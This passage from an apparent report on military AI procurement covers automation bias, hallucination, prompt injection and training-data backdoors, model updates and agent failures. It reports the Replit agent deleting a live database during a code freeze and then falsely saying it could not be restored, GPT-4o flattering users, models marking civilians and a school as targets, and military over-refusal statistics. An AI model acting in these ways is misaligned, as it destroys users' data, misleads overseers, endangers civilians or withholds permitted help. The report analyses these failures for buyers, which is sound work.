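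Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI could speed up such errors. He said militaries rarely ask suppliers for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them. A tool could search maps and public websites for signs that a listed military site is now a school. The Minab school had a website, so such a search might have raised doubt, although many schools in war zones have no website.

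More data will not make military sites less rare or stop an enemy from hiding them. It also cannot correct for places that a force never examines, as when the drone visited only one district. And a force may need to act in a new region before it can collect enough pictures of it. In that case, it is more honest to limit what people use the tool for than to assume that its results from elsewhere will hold.

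### Who counts as a target

Some disagreements about data come from disagreements about law. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that a member of an armed group loses protection from attack for as long as their continuous role is to take part in fighting. The US Defense Department's view is broader: membership of a hostile armed group can be enough. A cook for such a group might therefore be labelled a civilian in one data set and a target in another, even if both armies know what the cook does.

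Abraham's source said that Lavender's training data included civil defence workers. This could have been a mistake or a deliberate choice about whom to count as Hamas. More examples would correct a mistake, but if the choice was deliberate, a larger data set would teach the model to apply it more consistently.

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, defines a military objective partly by its use and by whether attacking it would offer a definite military advantage at the time. A warehouse may therefore qualify while it holds rockets but not after they are removed, even though it may look the same from above.

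Suppose the site-ranking tool flags all 100 military sites and 50 police stations. With the same pictures and the same model, all 150 flags are correct if the force's lawyers count those police stations as military, but only 67 per cent are correct if they count them as civilian.

The buyer's lawyers should write down what counts as military before anyone labels a picture, and have several people label the same sites independently. If the labellers disagree because a picture is blurred, a better one may resolve the disagreement. But if they disagree about whether a police station or a cook counts as military, the supplier should mark the case as disputed and leave the decision to the people legally responsible for it.

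## People who fail to catch the system's errors

The site-ranking tool flags 585 sites, of which 495 are civilian, so the force depends on its analysts to reject the civilian ones. Companies and armed forces often present human review as the safeguard against a system's mistakes, but such review can fail even when the reviewers are experienced and have time to act.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alert, as when an analyst never looks at a missile store that the tool did not flag. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong recommendation, such as a flag on a school. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a CSET study, trace automation bias to three levels:

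- the user, including what an analyst knows about the tool and how far they trust it and themselves;
- the design, such as a screen that shows a site's score but not the age of the picture;
- the organisation, including its training, rules and priorities, such as a quota of reviews per hour.

### Tesla Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a distance from the vehicle ahead, but the driver has to supervise it at all times. In 2016, Joshua Brown died in the first fatal American crash involving the system. The software apparently could not distinguish a white trailer from the bright sky, and Brown did not brake either. A few weeks earlier, he had posted a video of Autopilot saving him from a possible collision with a truck, according to Breaking Defense's *Artificial Stupidity*. Even a company insider could trust Autopilot too much. Shortly before the crash, Tesla's then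 president, Jon McNeill, wrote after testing it that he had driven past exits because he was "immersed in emails or calls".

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, did not blame Tesla for Brown's death, but it later reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. It set aside 489, for reasons such as too little data or another vehicle being at fault. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts the other 467 into three groups. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path, and these crashes killed 14 people. In 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions. In the remaining 111, the car left the road after the driver had switched off the automatic steering, apparently by accident.

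Many of these drivers had time to react. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that in 59 of the 109 frontal crashes with enough data, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact. Where records showed the driver's response, 82 per cent of drivers braked less than a second before the crash or not at all. Yet the drivers had passed Tesla's checks that they were paying attention.

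NHTSA also criticised Autopilot's design. The system resisted drivers who tried to adjust the steering and then switched its own steering off, whereas rival systems let the driver steer and then resumed. The name "Autopilot" suggested that the driver was not in control.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars by issuing a software update that made warnings more prominent and suspended drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Nearly 99 per cent of the cars had the update by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), but this does not show that the update works. In April 2024, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into the remedy, listing 20 further crashes. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) notes that owners had to opt in to part of the update and could easily reverse it.

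In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for a 2019 crash that killed Naibel Benavides Leon and injured her boyfriend. The driver had been using Autopilot and was reaching for a dropped phone. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame, but a judge upheld the $243 million verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla has appealed, and the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

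California's Department of Motor Vehicles ruled in December 2025 that Tesla's use of the terms "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" was misleading (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). The next month, Tesla stopped offering Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada. NHTSA is still investigating about 3.2 million vehicles with Full Self-Driving, which also needs a driver's supervision.

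In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson's *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* reported on partly redacted federal records. A record that a system was engaged does not prove that it caused a crash. According to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*, the NTSB found that the driver in one fatal Texas crash had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

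### Patriot and AEGIS

The US Army's Patriot system detects and fires at incoming aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode an operator must approve each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen.

In the first incident, the system classified the Tornado as a radar-homing missile. Accounts differ on what the crew did. Breaking Defense reported that Patriot units were in automatic mode, but Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita say that in some of the 2003 incidents a person confirmed a wrong identification in semi-automatic mode. The difference matters to a buyer because requiring human approval would not help much if a human had already approved the shot.

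*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that commanders put Patriot launchers on standby as a safeguard, so that someone could take a second look before a launch, but left the control software in automatic mode. Radar interference later created a false ballistic missile on the screen. The officer in charge ordered the launchers "to ready", meaning only that crews should prepare. Once a launcher was ready, the system fired, and the missile hit an F-18. The safeguard failed because the officer either did not know or had forgotten that the software was in automatic mode.

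Hawley, an Army psychologist who led the service's study of the human errors involved, blames the Army more than the crews. Patriot's automatic mode used logic from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there would be few friendly aircraft to hit by mistake. Hawley had warned of the danger in 1992. But after Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army cut training, used less experienced crews and taught them to trust the system. Jeffrey Ding puts more weight on how the Army bought and developed the software.

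The Army has since added checks on firing decisions and taught operators to question the system's identifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests when events didn't follow the script.

The Navy's AEGIS system does much the same job on ships, but the Navy gives people a larger role. Several qualified sailors help identify each aircraft or missile, and they can do this manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. This approach has its own risks. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. AEGIS had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were also fighting Iranian ships, reported a descending military aircraft.

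Crews that distrust a machine are not necessarily more cautious about firing. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that equipment for identifying friendly aircraft might be faulty, but it also told crews to assume an aircraft was hostile if it did not respond correctly and time was short. Such accidents have been too few, and their circumstances too different, to show whether the Army's approach or the Navy's is safer.

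### Which lessons hold for trained crews?

People struggle to monitor a machine that rarely fails, and this lesson from commercial AI applies well to the military. The problem affected the Uber safety driver in Tempe as well as Tesla's customers, and an Army general described Patriot duty as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley considers it unrealistic to expect anyone to stay alert through long periods when nothing happens, so better discipline is unlikely to solve the problem.

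Analysts with a queue of 585 sites have a different problem, which is too much work. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine from the 1980s, is a closer parallel. It stopped so often with unexplained error messages that operators got used to pressing a key to continue, sometimes dozens of times a day. They did the same when the errors were real, and six patients received overdoses, three of them fatal. Mikey Dickerson, a former head of the US Digital Service, uses the case in Military Times to argue that giving a person the sole job of approving a machine's actions is a design failure. His argument applies to a reviewer who does little more than click "approve", but it is too sweeping for one who has evidence and the time to check it.

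The lesson about user knowledge applies differently to armed forces. Tesla's customers could start using Autopilot without an exam, and many learned its limits by experience. An armed force can require training and remove people who fail. But it can also teach them the wrong thing. The Patriot crews were doing what the Army had trained them to do. Expertise doesn't make up for poor design. Boeing added software to the 737 Max without explaining it properly to pilots, who then reacted differently from how the company had assumed they would. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

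The advice to "watch the road" may not carry over to military AI. A Tesla driver can see a lorry through the windscreen, but a Patriot crew sees mainly what the system displays. Reviewers in that position need to be more attentive, and they also need a source of information separate from the system.

### Experiments on national-security decisions

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified aircraft, then decided whether to change their answers on the advice of an algorithm or a human analyst, the same task later given to the West Point cadets. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

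People who knew least about AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after advice from the algorithm. The chance was 25 per cent for people with some background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. A short introductory course could therefore increase reliance on a tool instead of improving judgement. But the measure includes people who rightly accepted good advice, so more changed answers do not always mean more automation bias.

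The West Point study by Kahn and colleagues compared cadets tested in 2025 with civilians from this survey. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the researchers estimated that cadets followed the algorithm's wrong advice 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent. This is encouraging, but the civilians took part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

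Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training". The researchers consider this trust well judged. However, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so a supplier's assurances might mislead trained users too.

The evidence of too little trust is weaker. The study reports that cadets rejected correct advice from the algorithm in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent, far more often than either group followed wrong advice. But these percentages seem to cover all the easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice was correct in only about half of them. If so, the cadets "rejected" nearly nine in ten correct recommendations, which is hard to believe given that they identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly in practice. Many probably kept their answer because the algorithm agreed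 with it. The researchers say they cannot separate distrust from confidence in a first answer.

Neither experiment measured errors of omission or tested serving officers on a long queue of real images, so a buyer should not use 8 per cent as the error rate for its own analysts.

### Reviewing 585 flags

Suppose analysts who spend 20 minutes on each site catch 80 per cent of the tool's false flags, while those who spend one minute catch 50 per cent. These rates are invented. For simplicity, suppose also that both groups approve all 90 military sites.

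| Review | Time | False flags that remain | Share of approved sites that are military |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes per site | 195 hours | 99 | 48% |
| 1 minute per site | 9.75 hours | 248 | 27% |
| 1 minute per site, then 20 minutes for each site that passes | 122 hours | 50 | 64% |

Both single reviews count as "human review", but the faster one leaves two and a half times as many civilian sites on the list. A commander under pressure may still be tempted to use the faster review because one analyst can finish it in a long day. The officers who described Lavender reported very brief checks, although Kahn and colleagues think early accounts of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong.

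The two-stage review looks best if the second analyst still catches 80 per cent of the false flags that the first one missed. But those may be the hardest cases, and the second analyst may check them less carefully after learning that a colleague has already approved them.

Errors of omission take much longer to find. The tool leaves 9,415 sites unflagged, and 10 of them are military. Analysts choosing at random would have to examine about 940 sites to find one military site, which would take more than 300 hours at 20 minutes each.

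### Comparing the remedies

Having people judge independently is the best-supported remedy. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make users think critically and verify the system's output themselves. An analyst could record a judgement before seeing the tool's score. This will not remove the problem, since participants in both aircraft experiments gave their own answer first and some still switched to a wrong one. Recording a judgement first also achieves little if analysts know that the tool flagged every picture in the queue. Mixing in unflagged sites would help, but adding 60 would take 20 more hours.

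The force can plant errors to find out whether analysts are catching 80 per cent of false flags or only half. It could add 50 known civilian sites with high scores to the queue. If analysts reject 40 of them, their true catch rate is probably between 70 and 90 per cent. The force should also plant known military sites, because an analyst who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score. It must keep a secure record of the planted sites and remove those sites before anyone uses the results.

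Planted errors might also keep analysts alert. Kahn and colleagues cite Lyell and Coiera's 2016 review, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. But neither aircraft experiment tested planted errors or workload limits, so the case for both rests more on reasoning than on direct evidence.

A workload limit keeps a 20-minute review from shrinking to one minute. An analyst who reviews sites for six hours a day can cover 18 at 20 minutes each, so the full queue needs about 33 analyst-days. A force that cannot spare that much time should have the tool flag fewer sites. But a minimum review time does not guarantee attention, just as Tesla's checks did not, so it works best alongside planted errors.

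Certification is useful only if the exam tests the right skill. According to Hawley, Patriot training concentrated on certifying crews for duty and did too little to develop their skills. An exam for the site-ranking tool should include unfamiliar buildings, old records and wrong scores reported with high confidence. Analysts should retake it when the supplier changes the model.

Improving the tool may help more than any of these measures. Cutting its false alarm rate from 5 to 1 per cent would leave 99 false flags before any review, as many as remain after 195 hours of carefully reviewing the original tool's flags.

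### People make mistakes without AI too

A list of errors that people failed to catch can make a system look worse than it is, because people working without the system also make mistakes. A fair evaluation compares how the whole team performs with the system and without it.

In 195 hours, analysts without the tool could examine 585 of the 10,000 sites. If they chose at random, they would find about 6 military sites, compared with 90 with the tool. If they also wrongly approved 20 per cent of the civilian sites they examined, they would add 116 of them to the list, compared with 99 with the tool. They would probably do better than this, because they would use other intelligence to choose sites and most ordinary houses are easy to rule out. Even so, the tool could have a large advantage despite its many false flags.

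The comparison changes if the tool leads the force to scan more territory. Scanning ten similar provinces instead of one would put about 990 civilian sites on the approved list, even with careful reviewers.

NHTSA found that attentive drivers could have avoided many crashes involving Autopilot, but nobody has reliably compared how often people crash with it and without it. Tesla mostly receives crash data when airbags or similar devices go off, and only 18 per cent of crashes reported to the police involve airbags.

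More human control would sometimes make the team perform worse. Hawley supports a high level of automation against a large ballistic missile attack, because people could not make the decisions fast enough. People using the site-ranking tool have time for a 20-minute review, because most buildings will remain in place that long.

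## False answers, manipulation and unwanted actions in general-purpose models

Armed forces often use the same general-purpose models as everyone else, such as ChatGPT on GenAI.mil or Claude in Maven, so a fault in the model itself can carry over directly to military use. By contrast, lessons from Tesla's software apply to Patriot launchers only by analogy, because the launchers run different software.

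The military version may still have different instructions, filters, documents and tools. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that evaluators should examine these together with the operators, the chain of command and the pace of work. A model that performs acceptably in a fixed test may behave very differently when staff must work through thousands of its outputs under pressure.

### Confident false statements

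A language model writes by repeatedly predicting a plausible next fragment of text. That process does not check whether a sentence is true, so it can produce false statements, known as hallucinations, that are as fluent as true ones. Developers can train a model to answer "I don't know", but many tests give no credit for that answer, which encourages guessing.

The best records of false answers come from courts. By June 2026, a public tracker had found 1,598 US court cases involving citations made up by AI, up from about 200 a year earlier, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026). One court imposed more than $110,000 in sanctions on lawyers who had submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations.

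The newest models almost never invent references, according to a Stanford study that Gubailovsky describes in the Russian magazine TechInsider, so the increase does not mean that models are getting worse. More lawyers may be using AI, some of them with older models, and more people are looking for the mistakes.

Models still get facts wrong, and published hallucination rates are easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering. It takes the questions a model failed to get right and counts how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of a partial answer or none:

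hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong + partial + unanswered)

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, with 79 per cent of questions right. Its net score, which rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones, is 67, so it got about 12 per cent wrong. It answered the remaining 9 per cent or so partially or not at all. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right, is therefore roughly 12 ÷ 21, or 57 per cent. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a rate of 4.2 per cent, which Voss reports is the lowest among models that get at least 45 per cent of questions right. It therefore got at most about 2.3 per cent of all questions wrong.

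A buyer who wants as many answers as possible might prefer Claude, while one who worries more about confident mistakes might prefer Gemini. The hallucination rate alone isn't enough to choose between them, because a model that declined every question would score zero. Artificial Analysis has removed questions that had become too easy, so its figures don't measure how often a model errs in everyday work.

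Models also make mistakes on easy questions. In a Google DeepMind test called Humanity's First Exam, the best model gave the right answer every time for 92.4 per cent of the questions (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*). The British fact-checkers Full Fact (2026) asked several models about fake content and false claims circulating online, including some about wars. Multiple models gave misinformation, even after Full Fact had published its findings on the same claims.

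Intelligence staff ask similar questions about similar material. The chatbot's reported mistake about the Chinese ship's cargo is the closest known military case, though its cause is still unknown.

Even low error rates add up in long documents. Suppose the force adds a language model to the site-ranking tool to summarise each of the 585 flagged sites in ten factual statements. If 2 per cent of statements are false and the errors are independent, a summary has about an 82 per cent chance (0.98^10) of containing no errors, and about 107 of the 585 would contain at least one false statement. An officer who checked five summaries would have a better than one-in-three chance of finding nothing wrong.

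### Planted instructions and poisoned data

A language model receives its user's request and the material it has to read as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish instructions from information. An attacker can therefore put an instruction in an email, web page or file and wait for a model to read it. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

In June 2025, the security company Aim disclosed a weakness of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads its users' emails and files. An attacker's email could have led the assistant to leak confidential data without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the weakness and said no customers had been affected, so this was a near harm.

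Intelligence work creates the conditions for this failure more often than most office work does, because analysts read the enemy's material every day. An enemy who expects analysts to obtain some of its documents could plant an instruction in them telling a model to leave a certain unit out of any summary. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) point out in *Mind the Gap* that Primer has advertised software that writes targeting reports automatically from public sources, where misinformation is common. False posts could mislead such a system even without planted instructions.

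Attackers can also interfere earlier, during training. Khlaaf and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can get their material into the huge data sets that developers collect from the web. People paid to rate a model's answers could also give bad ratings, deliberately or through carelessness. One possible result is a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes the model's output only when a particular trigger appears.

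Image models have the same weakness. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) cites research on backdoors in satellite and aerial data, and on physical attacks that fool software for spotting objects from the air.

Suppose someone has poisoned the site-ranking tool's training pictures so that it treats any building with a certain roof marking as civilian. If none of the 10,000 sites in the buyer's test has that marking, the tool will score as well as a clean one. To catch this backdoor, the buyer would have to search for the trigger or know where the training pictures came from. Most of the evidence for backdoors comes from researchers' demonstrations, so it is unclear how often real attackers use them, but an armed force has enemies with the money and motive to try.

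### Changes after an update

A supplier can retrain or replace a model without changing the product's name. A model uses the same learned parameters for every task, so training that improves one skill can unintentionally change others. In one commercial example, a 2025 update to GPT-4o made it flatter its users.

Military users could lose answers they depend on when a model's version or settings change. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) put 221 military questions to 31 public models. GPT-4.1 answered 12.5 per cent of them and the later GPT-5.2 only 4.2 per cent, so an office that moved to the newer model would have lost about two-thirds of its answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the later Gemini 3 Flash both answered 42.4 per cent. A setting can matter even more than the version. Grok 4.1 Fast answered 58.1 per cent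 with its reasoning mode off and 16.6 per cent with it on.

Updates also fix faults, so a force that refuses all of them would keep weaknesses that the supplier has already repaired in newer versions. The Stanford study found that nearly half of the weaknesses it examined had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, while three had become worse, including the tendency to agree with users.

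Overall accuracy may hide the change. In this invented update to the site-ranking tool, the totals stay the same:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Military sites found, out of 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Civilian sites flagged, out of 9,900 | 495 | 495 |
| Schools among the flagged civilian sites | 5 | 30 |
| Warehouses among the flagged civilian sites | 200 | 175 |

The supplier could truthfully say that accuracy remains about 95 per cent. But the tool now flags six times as many schools, and analysts who had learned to trust it on schools would have no reason to check those results more closely. The buyer would discover the change only by retesting each type of building after the update.

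### Agents that delete or alter things

An agent works in a loop in which the model picks an action, such as a database command, other software carries it out, and the model reads the result before picking the next action. The agent's permissions limit how much damage a bad choice can do. A written instruction to change nothing makes a bad choice less likely, but only a permission setting can block the command.

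In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent made by Replit. During a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change the working system, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported. It then generated a false message that Lemkin could not restore the data, but he recovered it by hand.

The agent also produced an apology saying it had panicked. The apology is only generated text and is poor evidence of what went wrong, so an investigator would need the command log. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones. Replit also improved its tools for restoring data and began work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

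Amazon has had two disputed cases. The first was a 13-hour interruption in December 2025 at AWS, its cloud computing business. Reuters relayed a Financial Times report that engineers had let Amazon's own agent, Kiro, make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blamed user error, "not AI". It said that someone had misconfigured the access controls, which could have happened with any tool, and that the fault affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions. Amazon did not confirm or deny in its statement that Kiro deleted anything, but the company did add a rule requiring a colleague to review access to live systems.

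The second case was a series of failures on Amazon's shopping site in March 2026. One lasted six hours and kept customers from checking out or seeing prices. More than 22,000 people reported problems during an outage that month, according to Fortune (2026). *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that an internal document first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a run of incidents, but that the reference to AI was deleted before a meeting about them.

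Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than they should have. Outsiders cannot tell whether AI contributed to the other failures. Even on Amazon's account, though, a person acted on confident advice based on an old document, much as people reportedly acted on old records at Minab.

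Both cases matter to a military buyer even if they were user error, as Amazon says, because armed forces misconfigure access controls too. Some of GenAI.mil's agents only search for documents and can do little harm beyond giving a wrong answer. An agent that tidies a target database is more dangerous, since it might merge the records of a barracks and a clinic or delete an entry from a list of protected sites. Staff could restore the entry from a backup, but they would have to notice the deletion before the next strike. None of the American military incidents in the AI Incident Database involves an agent deleting data, but this is weak reassurance because the military may keep such incidents secret.

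### Vals AI's test of target identification

In November 2026, an independent evaluator tested whether commercial models would find targets for weapons. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) describes three settings:

- Models marked targets in drone images. Most came from a computer-generated battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with soldiers, civilians, journalists and ambulances.
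- In a simulated survey, models reported whether people were visible in drone images. A strike followed each positive report, and the model then received a picture of the aftermath.
- Models marked and ranked targets in real satellite images of Minab, where the school that the United States bombed stands next to a military complex.

The test covered 14 models from eight developers (EconoTimes, *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests*, 2026). About half identified targets at the first request (Terrill, *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds*, 2026), and safeguards in the others were inconsistent. No developer's filter blocked any of the requests. In the drone images, models often marked civilians, ambulances and soldiers who were surrendering or incapacitated. Most models continued the survey after receiving pictures of casualties.

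In the Minab images, Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target in 69 per cent of 32 trials. Three OpenAI models never marked it in the same trials, but did so in 28 to 41 per cent of a second set when the researchers presented the task differently. The images dated from 2024 and 2025, years after the school had been fenced off from the base. Up-to-date images may therefore not be enough to protect a school if a model interprets them.

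The results do not show that Claude chose the school in February. Vals AI did not measure targeting accuracy, compliance with the law of war or performance in real American military workflows, and it did not ask the models to decide on strikes. Versions on military networks may also behave differently from those tested. General-purpose models were still too slow for live targeting, EconoTimes reports, but people could use them to label footage for training faster systems.

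Anthropic told TechCrunch that the examples broke its rules and that it was developing more safeguards. OpenAI said it was working on changes to its models that cover drones. An armed force may lawfully want help finding targets, so for a military buyer, errors such as marking ambulances as targets matter more than the lack of refusals.

### Refusing legitimate work

Models can also refuse legitimate questions from military users. A soldier may need to know how terrorists build bombs in order to avoid one, but a model may treat the question as dangerous. FitzGerald and colleagues tested models on 221 questions written by US Army veterans. Answer rates ranged from 66.7 per cent for DeepSeek R1 to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano.

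These figures are not typical refusal rates, because the veterans chose questions that models were likely to refuse. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models and would benefit from the finding. The test recorded whether a model answered, but not whether the answer was right. Despite these limitations, the differences between models are large enough to matter.

Further training on military material did not necessarily help. One of EdgeRunner's models, built from an open OpenAI model, answered 3 per cent of the questions, the same share as the original. Some refusals may be easier to remove. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned a blank for 12.8 per cent of the questions. The researchers think these blanks came from a separate filter that a military version could do without.

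Vals AI found that models refused too rarely, while FitzGerald and colleagues found that they refused too often. The two studies used different models and tasks, so both findings can be right. They suggest that refusals are a poor way to control military use, since a model may decline to answer a medic's question about a bomb and then mark an ambulance as a drone target. The force needs its own rules on who may use a model for what, and those rules should not depend on how someone words a request.

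### Should armed forces have separate models?

Khlaaf and colleagues argue that commercial models may be unsuitable for military intelligence and targeting altogether. Developers train them partly on personal information from the web or companies that sell data. Information used to target advertisements can also help to target people. Enemies can use the public models too, and researchers have recovered training data just by studying a model's outputs. Attempts to remove someone's data from a trained model can also expose it.

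Anthropic has tested its models on a related task, linking online accounts that belong to the same person. It warns that models could let small groups do this kind of intelligence work, which used to require expensive analysts. This supports the concern about surveillance, but much of the danger comes from data that users give the model, and cleaning up the training data would not prevent that.

On security, Khlaaf and colleagues stress traceability, a record of everything that went into a system during its development. Military and safety-critical systems normally require it. Commercial developers cannot fully trace the data and labour behind their models, so a buyer cannot rule out poisoning. The paper also quotes the Navy's chief information officer as saying commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases". The Pentagon has since put such models on its classified networks.

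Khlaaf and colleagues therefore want governments to consider separating military models from commercial ones, and to find out whether a model built without commercial sources would work better. They concede that such a model would still make mistakes and could still leak its training data.

The first argument for commercial models is that they are capable. In April 2026, ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok took the US Army War College's oral examination before panels of military and civilian faculty. Boyce (2026) reports that no examiner failed any of them. The results are little help in judging how the models handle planted instructions or whether they make unwanted deletions, but they suggest that a separate model would have to be very good to compete for staff work.

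Government development would also be expensive. Amazon alone projected capital spending of $200 billion for 2026, about 15 times what the Pentagon requested for autonomous systems that year. Not all of Amazon's spending is on AI, but the gap gives a rough idea of the budgets a government developer would have to compete with. Commercial developers can also spread their costs over many customers.

Wide use also helps people find faults. If a fault appears once in a million requests, a military model that handles 10,000 requests a day would show it about once every 100 days, while a public model that handles 100 million would show it about 100 times a day. Someone is far more likely to notice and report the fault in the public model. Wide use helps less with faults that only military material triggers, but enemies can also practise their attacks on the public model.

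Some military tasks may need different software in any case. Markoff, an interviewee in Washington Technology's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI* (2026), says that models like Claude cannot balance the competing goals of a large operation, in which aircraft, sensors and strikes have to follow one another within seconds. A specialised planning program might do this without the need for a new general-purpose model.

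The argument for separation is therefore weakest for office work and strongest for intelligence and targeting, where hostile material is common and errors can kill. Running a commercial model on an isolated network can keep military requests off the public service and let the force decide when to accept an update, but it doesn't change what the model learned from its training data.

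## Turning lessons into requirements and contract terms

A lesson about a failure protects an armed force only if someone is required to act on it. With commercial software, the supplier usually has to act, and the force must write that obligation into the contract. A promise that a tool will be "robust in poor light" does not create an enforceable obligation, because neither side could prove that the supplier had broken it.

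### From a lesson to a clause

A workable clause specifies the failure it should prevent, the behaviour the force wants, a measure of that behaviour, the evidence for settling any dispute, and a remedy. The three example clauses below are for the site-ranking tool and use invented numbers.

| Failure to prevent | Required behaviour | Measure | Evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Poor imagery.** An insurer's model missed roof damage in dark pictures | The tool finds military sites at dusk, in winter and through haze | In each condition, it finds at least 80% of military sites and flags at most 5% of civilian ones | The force's own test, on pictures the supplier has never seen | The supplier retrains the model at its own cost, and the fee falls until the tool passes |
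| **Model updates.** A new version of GPT-4o flattered its users | The supplier announces any change to the model, settings or filters and lets the force test it first | 30 days' notice and no unannounced changes | A version number stored with every scan | The force may keep or return to the old version at no extra cost |
| **Hidden incidents.** Arkansas's vendor found a fault only after a lawsuit, despite complaints | The supplier reports serious failures of the same underlying model, including those at other customers | Notice within 3 days of learning of a failure, and an account of its cause within 30 | The supplier's log of complaints and bug reports, open to inspection | The supplier pays to recheck affected sites, and the force may end the contract if the supplier hid a failure |

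The poor-imagery clause needs a separate figure for each image condition. Suppose 80 of the 100 military sites appear in clear pictures and 20 in poor ones. A tool that finds 78 of the sites in clear pictures and 12 of those in poor ones meets a requirement to "find 90 per cent of military sites", yet it misses 40 per cent of the sites in poor pictures. The contract also needs the limit on false flags, because a tool that flagged everything would find every military site. If the tool can mark a picture as unreadable, the contract should count that as a miss. Otherwise the supplier could pass the test by having the tool skip the hard cases.

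The remedy for a missed requirement has to cost the supplier more than fixing the model. Suppose the force pays $2 million a year and the tool finds 60 per cent of the sites in poor pictures, 20 points below the requirement. If the fee falls by 1 per cent for each missing point, the supplier loses $400,000 a year. If the contract has two years left and retraining costs $1 million, the supplier would save $200,000 by leaving the tool as it is. At 2 per cent a point, it would lose $1.6 million over the two years, so it would have good reason to retrain the model. A lower fee doesn't protect the people a bad flag might endanger, so the force should also limit the tool to clear pictures until it meets the requirement.

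A notice period for updates is realistic, at least on government networks. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic cannot patch a deployed Claude model like ordinary software. It has to train a replacement, which cloud companies and the Pentagon test before anyone uses it in operations. The contract should allow a shorter notice period for urgent security fixes and name the version the force is buying. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control, which was not using the government version.

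The disclosure clause is the hardest to enforce, since the force may never learn what the supplier left out. Penalizing every reported failure would give suppliers more reason to hide them, so it is better to penalize concealment but not honest reports. Suppliers also owe confidentiality to other customers, so the force may have to accept accounts of failures with the names removed.

### What auditors found in 13 purchases

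Few buyers write clauses like these. For its April 2026 audit, GAO studied 13 AI acquisitions at the Defense Department, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration. The auditors read 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025 and interviewed the officials involved, as well as officials at the Commerce Department. They picked the cases for variety, so the sample cannot show how common a problem is across government. Officials at all five agencies did, however, report difficulties in the same six areas:

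- **Expertise.** Agencies lacked data scientists and engineers who could write requirements and judge bids.
- **Rights to data and intellectual property.** The disaster agency FEMA could not share a tool's damage assessments with state and federal partners, because it had not obtained the rights when it signed.
- **Slow procedures.** Leaders at Veterans Affairs said an ordinary contract can take two years to award.
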